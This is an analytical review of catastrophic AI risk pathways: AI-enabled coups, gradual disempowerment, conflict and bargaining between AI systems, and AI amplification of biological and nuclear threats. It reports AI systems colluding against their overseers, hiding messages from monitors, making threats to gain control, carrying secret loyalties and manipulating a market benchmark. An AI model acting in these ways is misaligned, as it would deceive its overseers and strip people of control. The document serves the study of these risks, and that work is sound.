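An AI-enabled coup that nobody can reverse fits the definition of a takeover. For the billions of people without power, it would make little practical difference whether the AI systems enforcing the regime obeyed a dictator or pursued their own misaligned goals. Someone might also stage a coup with AI systems that only pretended to be loyal and later seized power for themselves.

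Clarke classed stable totalitarianism as an existing danger that AI makes worse. Mauricio replied that such stability is hardly plausible without AI, and his point applies equally to a coup that ends in permanent rule. Amplification is a better label for a coup that succeeds with AI's help but leaves the new regime as vulnerable as any other. Such a coup would be a risk factor, since an aggressive new government in a powerful state could make war more likely.

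Misuse could instead have its own category, which is roughly how Martin organises his report. The case for this is that making AI systems do what their operators intend is the main protection against a misaligned takeover, but it doesn't stop a coup by the operators and might even help them. The two problems still overlap. Davidson and colleagues point out that a secret loyalty deliberately built into an AI system closely resembles the deceptive behaviour that researchers fear could arise by accident in training. Some of the same tests might detect both. Takeovers by people using AI therefore fit better in the same category as takeovers by AI systems, provided that anyone estimating the probability of takeover says whether human plotters are included.

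### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without anyone staging a coup. The paper argues that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests, though imperfectly, for two reasons. People deliberately steer them, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also can't run without human labour and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. AI could end this dependence, which is easy to overlook because no society has ever existed without it.

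Workers receive around 60% of the United States' gross domestic product (GDP), and consumer spending makes up around 70% of it. A person can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and because the buyer earns money by working. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved on to others, but AI could compete with people at almost any mental work. Firms that kept people in charge would lose business to firms that didn't. Young people would have less reason to train for jobs they expected to disappear, which would speed up the change. As wages shrank, people would have less to spend, and a smaller share of the economy would produce what they want.

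Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, thanks to investments or government payments, but have less and less say over what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford food, land and energy because AI-run businesses outbid them. In the paper's simplified model, wages grow at first, then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages would be poor evidence that workers were safe. Kulveit and colleagues also report that the labour share of GDP has been remarkably stable for over a century, so it would not have given any warning so far.

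People might hope to keep their influence by owning the AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy as historical evidence against this. The aristocracy was rich and powerful when the industrial revolution began, but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example shows that owners can lose their position when a new source of wealth appears, though not that they end up with nothing.

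States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Historians have linked this dependence to the growth of public education and political rights, because governments that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had to offer them something in return. A state that taxed AI companies and used AI police would need its citizens much less. The nearest comparison is the rentier state, which lives largely on income such as oil revenue. Rentier states tend to be less answerable to their citizens, because they can do without citizens' taxes and can pay to keep the army and the elite loyal. They are the best real-world evidence for the argument, but not decisive evidence. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, though it has also kept taxing its citizens. Even the most autocratic oil states rely on human soldiers, so no country has tested the full claim.

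The cultural part of the argument treats ideas as spreading from person to person. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them, which limits the damage it can do. AI systems that write, recommend and pass on ideas could keep such an ideology alive without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues mention Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, as an early example of culture that spreads easily through machines. Users shared their conversations with it, the conversations became part of later training data, and models from other companies now adopt the character after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and the example shows only that a pattern can spread this way.

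Democracies use the state to correct the economy and public opinion to correct the state, but these checks may not restore human influence once it is lost. Kulveit and colleagues argue that power in one area can also be used to weaken people's position in the others, as tobacco companies did for decades by spending money to shape both laws and attitudes. Even a sensible remedy in one area can create a problem in another. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, it would solve the immediate problem of poverty, but citizens would then depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them for taxes. A dispute between them would become much more dangerous for the citizens than for the government.

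"Gradual Disempowerment" concludes that people could eventually become unable to meet even their basic needs, which could lead to extinction. It adds that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing this. Aligning each AI system with its user's wishes would not be enough, because people as a whole could lose influence even if every system did exactly what its user asked.

### Goals that are easy to measure

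Part 1 of Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes another slow loss of control, with a different cause. Machine learning works best when a computer can measure success, and many of the things people care about are hard to measure. A police force, for example, can measure reported crime more easily than actual safety. A powerful system that minimised reported crime might suppress complaints, hide failures and create a false sense of security. At first people would notice such problems and correct the measures. As the systems grew more complex, people would find it harder to work out what had gone wrong and would turn to AI for help. Eventually, millions of systems pursuing simple goals would resist large attempts to fix the problem. Human intentions would no longer determine where society was heading, although nobody would have decided to give up control.

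People usually discover where a new tool fails and stop using it there, but this may be harder with the systems in Christiano's scenario, which act without waiting for approval and whose results look good. George Dantzig, who invented an important method for solving optimisation problems in the 1940s, once used it to plan his own diet. The computer recommended 500 gallons of vinegar. After he took vinegar off the list of foods, it recommended 200 stock cubes a day. Dantzig gave up on the plan because the advice was obviously absurd, and he lost nothing by ignoring it.

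Christiano and Kulveit's group also disagree about what would solve the problem. In the comments on his essay, Christiano wrote that he was describing what happens if researchers fail at intent alignment, which means building AI that tries to do what its operators want. Better alignment would prevent his scenario, but gradual disempowerment could happen even if alignment succeeded.

In the same comments, Carl Shulman and Christiano debated whether a slow loss of control could last. Shulman thought a partial loss of control would be unstable. If people still had fairly well-aligned AI, they would use it to improve alignment and undo the damage. If they no longer had the power to do so, they would soon lose nearly all control over the future, including control of armies. Christiano conceded that Part 1 was misleading in that the slow phase could look brief to an onlooker, with an open takeover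 by robots perhaps about a year later. He still thought the outcome would be decided in the slow phase, because people would have no chance to act by the time robot armies appeared. His answer depends on very fast progress. If progress is slower, the partial loss of control might last for decades, and the main dispute becomes whether people would use their remaining power to repair things, as Shulman claimed.

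### The case against a smooth decline

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička argues that gradual scenarios treat technology as the force that drives history and the public as an audience. He examines Kulveit's paper and Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account, in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He says that every feedback loop in both makes things worse, although loops that slow a process down are common in the history of technology.

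Jedlička's main evidence is that people have often fought back. English textile workers known as the Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830 to 1834. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on AI. The workers AI threatens today are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were. He expects two opposing camps to form, one of people whose jobs depend on AI and the other of people who have lost work or freedom because of it.

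He also doubts that AI will spread evenly. The European Union has strict AI laws and strong social protection, China's government controls both companies and public debate, and the United States has left most decisions to industry. Different places should therefore have different futures, which doesn't fit the global and permanent disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

The critique's most original idea is what Jedlička calls a social singularity. This would be an upheaval that people cause because they expect a technological singularity, the supposed point at which AI progress becomes explosive. The upheaval could happen before that point. The mechanism resembles a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. Fear of AI could have the opposite effect, because people who expect AI to disempower them could stop its development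 and so help to prevent that outcome.

Defenders of the gradual scenario have a good answer to the point about resistance. Strikes work because employers need workers, and mutinies work because rulers need soldiers, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that dependence. All of Jedlička's examples come from societies that still needed the protesters, and he notes that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived. His history is strong evidence that people would resist, but much weaker evidence that late resistance would succeed. People would need to act while they still had leverage, and slow change could make that difficult, especially if living standards were rising.

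Kulveit and colleagues partly answer the objection about uneven adoption. They fear that countries that hold back would lose ground economically to those that don't, leaving the most power with the states whose citizens had the least influence. This argument would fail if strict rules cost a large economy little, or if citizens in the leading countries demanded them too. Nobody knows how much such rules would cost.

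Attachment to AI could also weaken resistance. Jedlička describes a 2026 experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that could not speak. He treats attachment as one of several forces that could send societies down different paths, because other people may react against AI that seems to limit their freedom. He also accepts that some paths could end in the disempowerment Kulveit's group fears, and that an uprising could fail and leave the existing order stronger. If he is right, a smooth, universal decline in human influence is less likely, though he does not estimate its probability. His account also adds violent conflict to the ways the transition could go wrong.

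### Where gradual disempowerment belongs

Gradual disempowerment looks like a takeover if judged by who holds power at the end, because AI systems would run the economy and the state, and people could not regain control. But it may be wrong to say that these systems hold power, since a million of them could each be carrying out instructions from some company or ministry, with none in charge. The word "takeover" also suggests an opponent whom someone could have stopped, and there might not be one in this case.

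Clarke classified value erosion, the scenario on his list closest to gradual loss of human influence, as risk amplification. In favor of this placement, competition pushed companies and governments to act against people's interests long before AI, and oil states show that a government can grow less responsive when it needs its citizens less. The argument against it is that these older dangers were always limited, because companies needed customers and armies needed soldiers. Only AI, or something much like it, could create a world that doesn't need people at all, so that danger would be new rather than an existing one made worse.

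*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* supports treating gradual loss of control as a separate category. The 2025 paper classes it as unintentional, as the work of many agents and as non-linear, meaning that it has no single chain of cause and effect. It adds that much of the risk management would have to happen downstream, in how society adopts AI and whether people can still meet their needs. This is a good practical reason for a separate category, because a developer can test a model for deception but not for a collapse in wages. The paper's definition is less helpful. It describes small disruptions that weaken society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe, which is closer to Kasirzadeh's account than to Kulveit's. In gradual disempowerment, society might never break down, and could go on working very well for purposes other than people's.

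Gradual disempowerment makes sense as a separate category only if it can lead to a permanent loss of human influence without a takeover. If Shulman is right that any lasting loss of influence soon turns into an open seizure of power, gradual disempowerment is an early stage of takeover, and listing both would count one catastrophe twice. If AI systems could instead leave people comfortable and powerless for centuries without ever openly seizing power, the two are different outcomes, and an estimate that covers only seizures of power is too low.

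## Conflict between AI systems

AI systems could also cause a catastrophe by fighting each other, even if each did what its owners wanted. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out that aligning each system with its user doesn't prevent conflict when users' interests diverge.

Highly capable AI systems could fight instead of making a deal, even though fighting destroys things that both sides want. Political scientists have long studied why states do this, and their explanations also apply to AI systems.

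### Why rational agents fight

The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that war brings losses to both sides. Whatever the result, both would have done better to agree on it beforehand and avoid those losses. An explanation of war therefore has to show both why each side wanted to win and what kept them from finding a deal that both preferred to fighting.

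Suppose two AI systems, A and B, both want the same 100 units of computing power. If they fight, the winner takes everything, A wins with probability 0.6, and each side loses 10 units. On average, fighting is worth 50 units to A (60 minus 10) and 30 to B (40 minus 10). Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 units is better for both than a fight. More generally, if A wins with probability p, and the losses from fighting are c_A and c_B as shares of the prize, the acceptable shares for A run from p − c_A to p + c_B. Because both sides lose something by fighting, this range exists as long as the prize can be divided, neither side is risk-seeking, and both agree on the odds.

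Now suppose B believes that it would win with probability 0.7. It expects 60 units from fighting, so it demands at least 60. A still demands at least 50, so no division of 100 units satisfies both. Their estimates of winning add up to 130%, and the extra 30 points are more than the 20 units that the two sides together would lose by fighting. If each side would lose 20 units by fighting, A would accept 40 and B would accept 50, which would leave room for a deal. More destructive wars are easier to avoid because a deal is possible even when the two sides disagree more about who would win.

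Fearon argues that fully rational parties with the same information would agree on the odds, so the disagreement must come from private information, such as a secret weapon. Sharing that information could resolve the disagreement, but each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Suppose B knows whether it is weak, with a 40% chance of winning, or strong, with a 70% chance. A considers both equally likely and can make one final offer. Offering B 60 units guarantees peace and leaves A with 40. If A offers 30, a weak B accepts and leaves A with 70, but a strong B fights, which is worth only 20 to A. The low offer is worth 45 to A on average, so A makes it despite a 50% chance of a fight. B can't prevent this by announcing that it is strong, because a weak B would gain 30 units by making the same claim.

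The other main cause is that the two sides can't make binding promises. Suppose A would win with probability 0.6 today, but B is growing quickly and A's chance next year will be only 0.2. If B can renegotiate the division next year, A can expect to get between 10 and 30 units, whereas fighting now is worth 50. B could promise to leave A with 50 units next year, but once B was stronger it would have no reason to keep the promise, and nobody could enforce it. A therefore attacks, although both would have preferred a promise that B could not break. This problem could be severe for AI systems if their abilities grow quickly and unevenly.

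Wars can also start because a prize can't be divided, as when France and Prussia fought after a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. Fearon considers this explanation logically sound but less convincing, because the parties can usually compensate each other or draw lots, as Mafia families have done with construction contracts. In the example, a lottery that gave A a 60% chance of the whole prize would be worth 60 units to A and 40 to B, which is better for both than fighting. But if B lost the draw, it would get nothing by accepting the result and could still expect 30 from fighting. Powell (2006) concludes that indivisible prizes are really a commitment problem, since the difficulty is making the loser accept the result.

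*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the same model to war between AI and humans. It argues that information and commitment problems are especially likely in this case, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, people cannot easily interpret AI systems, and the two sides analyse information differently. Such a war would count as takeover if its outcome determined whether humans kept control.

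### Why AI systems might bargain better than states

Jesse Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* examines whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities or better, could escape these problems. AI systems have some options that governments lack, such as giving a rival a copy of themselves to inspect. In the example, a strong B would let A test the copy, and a weak B that refused would reveal its weakness. Once the strongest parties prove their strength, anyone who stays silent looks weaker, so the next strongest have a reason to prove theirs as well. Economists call this process unravelling.

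Unravelling can fail if the proof also reveals something an opponent could exploit, such as the design of a weapon. Clifton suggests that the two systems could create copies that inspect each other and report back only what the bargain requires, such as the odds of victory. The systems would then have to commit to the resulting deal, which they could do by jointly building a new system whose only goal was to carry it out.

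Similar systems might also cooperate because they are similar. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two prisoners gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. An agent facing a near copy of itself might cooperate because it expects the copy to make the same choice. Hammond and colleagues note that some decision theorists defend this reasoning, though it would help only when the opponents are alike.

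Clifton gives several reasons why capable systems might still fight. They may be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can inspect a rival or design a trustworthy successor. A system that spent time making itself more transparent might also fall behind a rival that didn't. Even very advanced civilisations might be too complex to verify if the only way to learn how willing one is to fight were to run resource-intensive simulations of it.

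The case for optimism therefore depends partly on the order in which these abilities arrive, and the early signs are not reassuring. OpenAI's agents could already break into another company's systems in July 2026, whereas Hammond and colleagues described many results on credible commitment between AI systems as still very theoretical. Clifton also warns that a modest improvement in credibility might lead systems to make more threats, and so increase the total losses from conflict.

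### Commitment races

AI systems could still fight even if they were perfectly honest and could make unbreakable promises. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Each driver therefore wants to do this first, and if both do it at once, they crash.

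The same thing can happen in the bargaining example even if the two systems agree about their relative strength. Suppose A binds itself to accept nothing below 65 units while B binds itself to accept nothing below 40. Either demand alone would leave the other side better off than fighting, but together they exceed the 100 units available, so the systems fight. Clifton considers incompatible commitments a central example of how rational agents could end up in catastrophic conflict, because each may have to choose its commitment before it knows the other's. An AI system might be able to commit faster and more firmly than any government by changing its own code. Two systems could even commit to punishing unfair demands and discover much later that they had different ideas of what was fair.

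Clifton cites work by Eliezer Yudkowsky on bargaining between agents with different standards of fairness. Suppose two agents can share $10 if they agree on a split and otherwise get nothing. One demands $6, but the other thinks $5 is fair. If the second agent accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, the demand earns slightly less than $5 on average, so the first agent gains nothing by committing to it. However, more than one in six such demands ends with both agents getting nothing. The policy also deters only agents that anticipate it, so an agent that has already bound itself without considering what others would do will still make its demand.

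*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that artificial superintelligence (ASI) could avoid commitment races if each system settled on its own commitment before simulating its rival, so that the rival's commitments could not influence the choice. In a note dated April 2025, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument. The remaining claim is that the proposed method would stop a small overlap, like the five units above, from turning into a disaster, which would be valuable but is much weaker than the title's claim.

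### Threats and spite

An agent that makes a threat offers its target only to refrain from causing harm. Carrying out the threat after a refusal usually harms both sides, so it makes sense only if the threatener committed to it in advance. This commitment can benefit the threatener even if most targets refuse. Suppose the threatener gains 10 units when a target gives in and loses 1 unit when it carries out a threat. If one target in five gives in, the threatener gains an average of 2 units per threat and loses 0.8, for a net gain of 1.2. This calculation leaves out retaliation, which deters many human threats but may not deter a system that is hard to identify or attack.

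The ability to commit can also protect potential victims. Hammond and colleagues compare this to refusing to negotiate with terrorists, since nobody gains by threatening a target known never to give in. The danger comes when a threatener and a target each commit without knowing that the other has.

Training might also give systems a preference for conflict. Clifton gives the example of spite, a willingness to accept losses in order to harm someone else. Evolution can favour spite when success depends on doing better than rivals, and AI training could do the same if developers select the agents that perform best against opponents. In the bargaining example, if each system values a one-unit loss to its rival as much as a half-unit gain of its own, the acceptable shares for A shrink from between 50 and 70 to between about 57 and 63. If each values the rival's loss as highly as its own gain,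 so that it cares only about its lead, only a 60–40 split remains, and a slight disagreement about the odds is enough to cause a fight.

AI systems could also learn human biases from their training data, including ones that make people more aggressive than they would endorse on reflection. Developers could try to remove these dispositions, but first they would have to find the training conditions that produce them. Training can reward hostile behaviour even when hostility is not part of the goal. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent trained only to maximise profit learned to manipulate a simulated financial benchmark, misleading the rest of the market.

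### When conflict becomes existential

Most conflicts between AI systems would not threaten humanity. Two systems might fight over advertising space or computing power, and their owners would bear the loss. A conflict becomes an existential risk if the systems control weapons, energy supplies or food production on a large scale and their fight destroys what people need to survive or rebuild.

The bargaining model also shows how a fight that both systems accept could be ruinous for humanity. A and B each weigh a deal against only their own losses from fighting, 10 units each. If humans would also lose 1,000 units, that loss affects a system's decision only if the system cares about people or answers to someone who does. Clifton similarly distinguishes conflict that harms AI systems from conflict that harms people.

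AI systems could also threaten humans. A system could threaten to publish private information or disable a power grid unless people gave it money or access. A much more capable system could threaten to kill everyone unless people gave it permanent control. If people gave in, the result would be a takeover. If they refused, the system might carry out the threat because it had already committed to doing so.

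The worst possible threats are against people's moral values, and they could lead to s-risks, the risks of astronomical suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that threats against altruistic values, made by powerful AI systems or by people using them, may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. Someone who cares about all sentient beings will give up more to prevent suffering than someone who doesn't, so a threatener has reason to threaten to cause it. If creating the suffering digital people of Clarke's example takes little computing power, the threat is also easy to carry out.

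A commenter on the Center's agenda saw few plausible paths to s-risks, because an AI system with no moral views would normally have no reason to make people suffer instead of letting them die. He agreed that threats were the most plausible exception, but thought that most people concerned with AI safety should put other problems first, unless they gave overwhelming weight to suffering. Another commenter replied that if an intergalactic civilisation spent just 0.01% of its resources on simulations containing suffering, the total could exceed all the suffering that has ever existed on Earth.

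The second commenter's example does not involve conflict, so classifying s-risks only under conflict between AI systems would miss some of them. It also shows that an s-risk need not be an existential risk, since a civilisation could waste 0.01% of its resources in horrible ways and still fulfil most of its potential. All these scenarios assume that digital minds can suffer, and nobody knows whether they can. The Center gives reasons for taking conflict seriously as a source of s-risk but no probability. The Center on Long-Term Risk has since repeated in general terms that s-risks from deliberate harm are among the largest in expectation.

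### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort failures involving several AI agents by the agents' goals and whether people want them to cooperate. Their categories cover everyday failures as well as existential risks.

| Failure | What the agents want | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same thing | They fail to act together | Two driving agents follow different rules for making way |
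| Conflict | Different but partly compatible things | They miss an outcome that all of them would prefer | Agents fish a shared lake until it is empty |
| Collusion | Their goals may differ, but people want them to compete or check each other | They cooperate at someone else's expense | Pricing programs keep fuel prices high |

"Conflict" here means any failure, violent or not, to reach an outcome that would make at least one agent better off and none worse off, when the agents' interests differ but are not completely opposed. For example, it would be conflict if AI assistants reserved tables at every restaurant in town so that their users could choose later, leaving diners as a group worse off. The wars Fearon describes also count, since both sides would have preferred a deal.

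The report lists seven risk factors that can contribute to any of the three failures.

- **Information asymmetries.** Some agents know things that others don't, as the seller of a used car knows about its faults.
- **Network effects.** A small change in a few agents, or in how they connect, changes the behaviour of the whole group.
- **Selection pressures.** Training and competition favour agents with harmful habits.
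- **Destabilising dynamics.** Agents that keep adapting to each other enter feedback loops. One of the report's cases is the 2010 Flash Crash, a sudden collapse of US share prices.
- **Commitment and trust.** Agents can't make believable promises, so they miss deals that would benefit them all.
- **Emergent agency.** A group of harmless systems develops abilities or goals that none of them has alone.
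- **Multi-agent security.** Attackers can use many agents at once, or exploit weaknesses that spread from one agent to the next.

Information asymmetries and commitment problems are Fearon's two main causes of war, and selection pressures cover dispositions such as spite. The other four factors don't require agents to bargain. They add to an account built around rational opponents by describing how a group can do damage that no member planned. The factors can also combine. Hammond and colleagues give the example of a conflict that starts because one side lacks information, escalates through feedback, and continues because neither side trusts the other to stop.

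### Experiments with language-model agents

Hammond and colleagues ran a driving experiment in which one copy of GPT-3.5 learned to move right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another learned to move left, following Indian conventions. The two specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for unspecialised models. They failed because they followed different rules, not because either was incompetent or selfish. Better communication should solve many such problems, so Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI improves. They do not expect the same of conflict, because agents with opposed incentives may become better at acting on them.

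GovSim, a 2024 benchmark by Piatti and colleagues, gave 15 language models shared resources to manage. Agents fished in a lake, grazed animals on common land or ran factories that polluted the same water. Agents gained immediately by taking more, but the resource collapsed if the group took too much. Even the best models sustained the resource in only 54% of cases. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better. The experiment still shows that agents can use up something they all need without any of them being hostile.

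In another 2024 study, Rivera and colleagues put AI agents in charge of eight imaginary countries. All five models they tested showed some escalation, including arms races, even when the scenario started out neutral and peaceful options were available.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) more directly tests the problem Fearon describes. Its agents play a repeated security dilemma, in which steps one side takes to protect itself make the other less safe. In one condition, 65% of games ended in conflict. Adding a third agent raised the probability of war by 16.3 percentage points compared with the baseline, and telling the agents when the game would end also raised it. Game theorists would expect the second result, because the last round leaves no future cooperation to protect. Each agent therefore has reason to attack in that round, and its rival, expecting this, has reason to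 attack sooner. Wars often broke out early, which suggests that many agents responded to uncertainty by attacking at once instead of waiting to learn about their opponents.

The finding that three agents fight more often than two is the most relevant to AI risk, since a world with many powerful systems would have far more than three. The results also held when the researchers left out any single model, so one unusually aggressive model did not produce them. But the agents had nothing real to lose, and they may have been repeating how people write about war. The percentages are evidence about how these models play a particular game, but they are not estimates of the probability of a real war between AI systems.

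Research on threats is at an earlier stage. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) tests whether agents can deflect threats towards a harmless substitute goal, using 101 threat scenarios built with GPT-4.

### Cooperation against humans

Some researchers worry more about AI systems cooperating too well than about them fighting. Many proposals for safe AI use one system to check another and assume the two won't cooperate against the people relying on them. The agents involved in the Hugging Face attack worked together on a large scale without their developers' permission, and gave up some of their own results to help the group.

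Evidence of collusion comes from markets as well as laboratories. In 2017, many German petrol stations began to use pricing programs that responded partly to competitors' behaviour. Hammond and colleagues describe a study by Assad and colleagues, which found that profit margins rose by 28% where two stations competed and by 9% across all markets with more than one station. The programs seem to have learned that high prices were profitable. They were much simpler than today's language models, so collusion does not require sophisticated planning.

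In a laboratory study by Motwani and colleagues, one model tried to hide a message in ordinary text so that another model could read it but an equally capable overseer would not notice. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5, and the older GPT-2 could not do it at all. The researchers had not trained the models to hide messages. Success rates rose when the two models shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked, as copies of the same system easily could. A 26% success rate is still too low for models to conspire reliably, since one detected message could expose the rest. But the improvement between models suggests that overseers will have to improve too.

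The experiments on shared resources seem to suggest the opposite, since agents that empty a lake of fish are not obviously capable of uniting against humanity. The agents' goals may explain the difference. In GovSim, each agent gained by taking more for itself, while the Hugging Face agents came from the same developer and were trying to pass similar tests. Systems with similar goals may cooperate against outsiders more easily than systems that serve rival owners. Systems could also form alliances that fight each other.

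Humans would not necessarily benefit if AI systems became good enough at bargaining to avoid every war. In Fearon's model, a party's share depends on what it could get by fighting. Suppose a group of AI systems would certainly defeat humans in a fight over the 100 units, but would lose the equivalent of 10 units in doing so. The group would refuse any deal that gave it less than 90, and humans, who would gain nothing by fighting, would get at most 10 units and possibly none. Humans would do better if some of the systems bargained on their behalf, or if they still controlled something the systems needed.

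## AI as an amplifier of biological, nuclear and cyber threats

Pandemics, nuclear war and crippling cyberattacks belong under risk amplification because people could cause them without AI, but AI could make each more likely or more destructive.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), a paper on how smaller wars affect terrorism, treats the expected harm from catastrophic attacks as the product of the number of attempts, the share that succeed and the damage from each success. If AI doubled both the attempts and the success rate, expected harm would quadruple even if attacks became no deadlier. The paper rates more attempts and more successes as likely or probable for attacks planned with AI's help, but greater severity as only a realistic possibility. Existential risk depends above all on severity, because humanity can recover even from many attacks if most people survive them.

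### Biological weapons

A biological catastrophe involving AI would begin with a model that has dangerous knowledge and a person who wants to use it. That person would need to choose a pathogen, obtain materials, do the laboratory work and release the pathogen, which would then have to spread. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* treats the model's knowledge as the hazard, although the same knowledge is useful for medical research. In September 2025 the paper reported no known credible claims that AI had suggested a previously unknown route to a biological weapon. Until then, the worry was that AI would bring existing expertise to people who lacked it. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe this as removing bottlenecks, so that one motivated person might do what used to take a team of experts.

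A demonstration in 2023 made officials in Washington take AI-assisted biological threats seriously. According to RAND's *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026), the scientist and former UN weapons inspector Rocco Casagrande went to a government briefing next to the White House with a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could cause a deadly pandemic if assembled properly. He said that a chatbot had told him what he needed. The commentary concludes that the barriers to engineering a pandemic have fallen. But Casagrande was a trained scientist and the ingredients were still unassembled, so although the demonstration was good evidence about access to information, it was poor evidence about what a beginner could do with it.

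The historical record favours the sceptics. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, according to CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center. Homeland Security Newswire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* reports that terrorists have since produced only crude weapons of low lethality. It nevertheless predicts that AI and synthetic biology will let terrorists create pathogens, partly because many terrorists are well educated. It argues that the present warnings are more believable than those before the Iraq war because they come from AI executives rather than politicians. This is a weak reason, since executives can also be wrong about biology, and the laboratory evidence is a better guide.

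### What beginners could do with an AI model

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, without safety classifiers, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants spent up to eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, working without guidance on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used was harmless.

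The main test was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), as did five in the internet group (6.6%), so the trial found no benefit on this measure. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five separate tasks, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The clearest difference was in keeping cells alive and growing, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group.

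Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues afterwards fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anywhere from a modest reduction to more than a doubling. The model's estimate for the whole three-task sequence was only 1.32, although three successive gains of 1.4 would multiply to 2.7. At 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, more people reached the stage with AI than without it.

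The trial is better at ruling out a huge effect than a smaller one that would still be dangerous. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. At the completion rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and they simplified some tasks. A real attacker would face all of these difficulties.

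Other limits of the trial suggest the danger could be greater. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and the models often recommended wrong DNA sequences and reagents without beginners being able to recognise the errors. Someone with a few years of training could spot such errors and ask better questions. Systems built for biology have also become more accurate since the trial. The trial tested untrained people using models that developers have since replaced several times, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

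Later assessments disagree. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* cites a December 2025 RAND paper in which Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey concluded that current models increase the risk of biological weapons. It adds that, if this is right, attacks may be more severe than it assumed. According to *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), by October 2026 developers were treating a major AI-assisted biological attack as a credible concern in their own model reports. However, a May 2026 article in CTC Sentinel found limited evidence that generative AI fundamentally changes terrorism. Both can be right, because a developer may judge that its model has enough knowledge to help an attacker before anyone has seen an attacker benefit much from it.

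Even a successful attack would usually fall far short of an existential catastrophe. COVID-19 killed about 0.09% of the world's population by the World Health Organization's estimate, and the Black Death killed perhaps 40% of Europe's, as The Cipher Brief's *25 Years After 9/11, the Next Global Shock Could be Worse* (2026) points out. Europe recovered from the Black Death. An attacker trying to cause extinction would have to reach people on remote islands and in closed communities, and overcome natural resistance, quarantine and new vaccines, which AI could help scientists develop faster.

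Past pandemics offer less reassurance about engineered pandemics than about natural ones, because nobody designed the plague to kill as many people as possible. That is the best argument for keeping biology on the list of possible sources of extinction. But the argument concerns what someone might one day design, and the trial's results provide almost no evidence about that, because making a known virus is a different problem from inventing a far worse one.

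### Nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence works when each side could still strike back after being attacked. States protect this ability by hiding some of their weapons on submarines or mobile land launchers. Clarke worried that AI could help a rival find them, for example by searching huge numbers of satellite images for small signs of movement.

Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers and its rival has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one. On average ten would survive, enough to destroy several cities. If the chance rose to 99%, only one would survive on average, and there would be a 37% chance that none did, assuming the launchers' fates are independent. Hardly any leader would accept a 63% chance of nuclear retaliation, so AI would have to be almost perfect before a surprise attack looked attractive.

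Fear that AI can find nuclear launchers could do damage long before AI can reliably find them. A government that thought its launchers were visible, rightly or wrongly, might keep them ready to fire at short notice or let more officers order a launch, which would make a false alarm more likely to start a war. The government would be in a similar position to the declining power in Fearon's model, which has a reason to fight before it loses its strength. AI could also improve decoys and concealment, which might reduce the problem, but only if the government trusted them.

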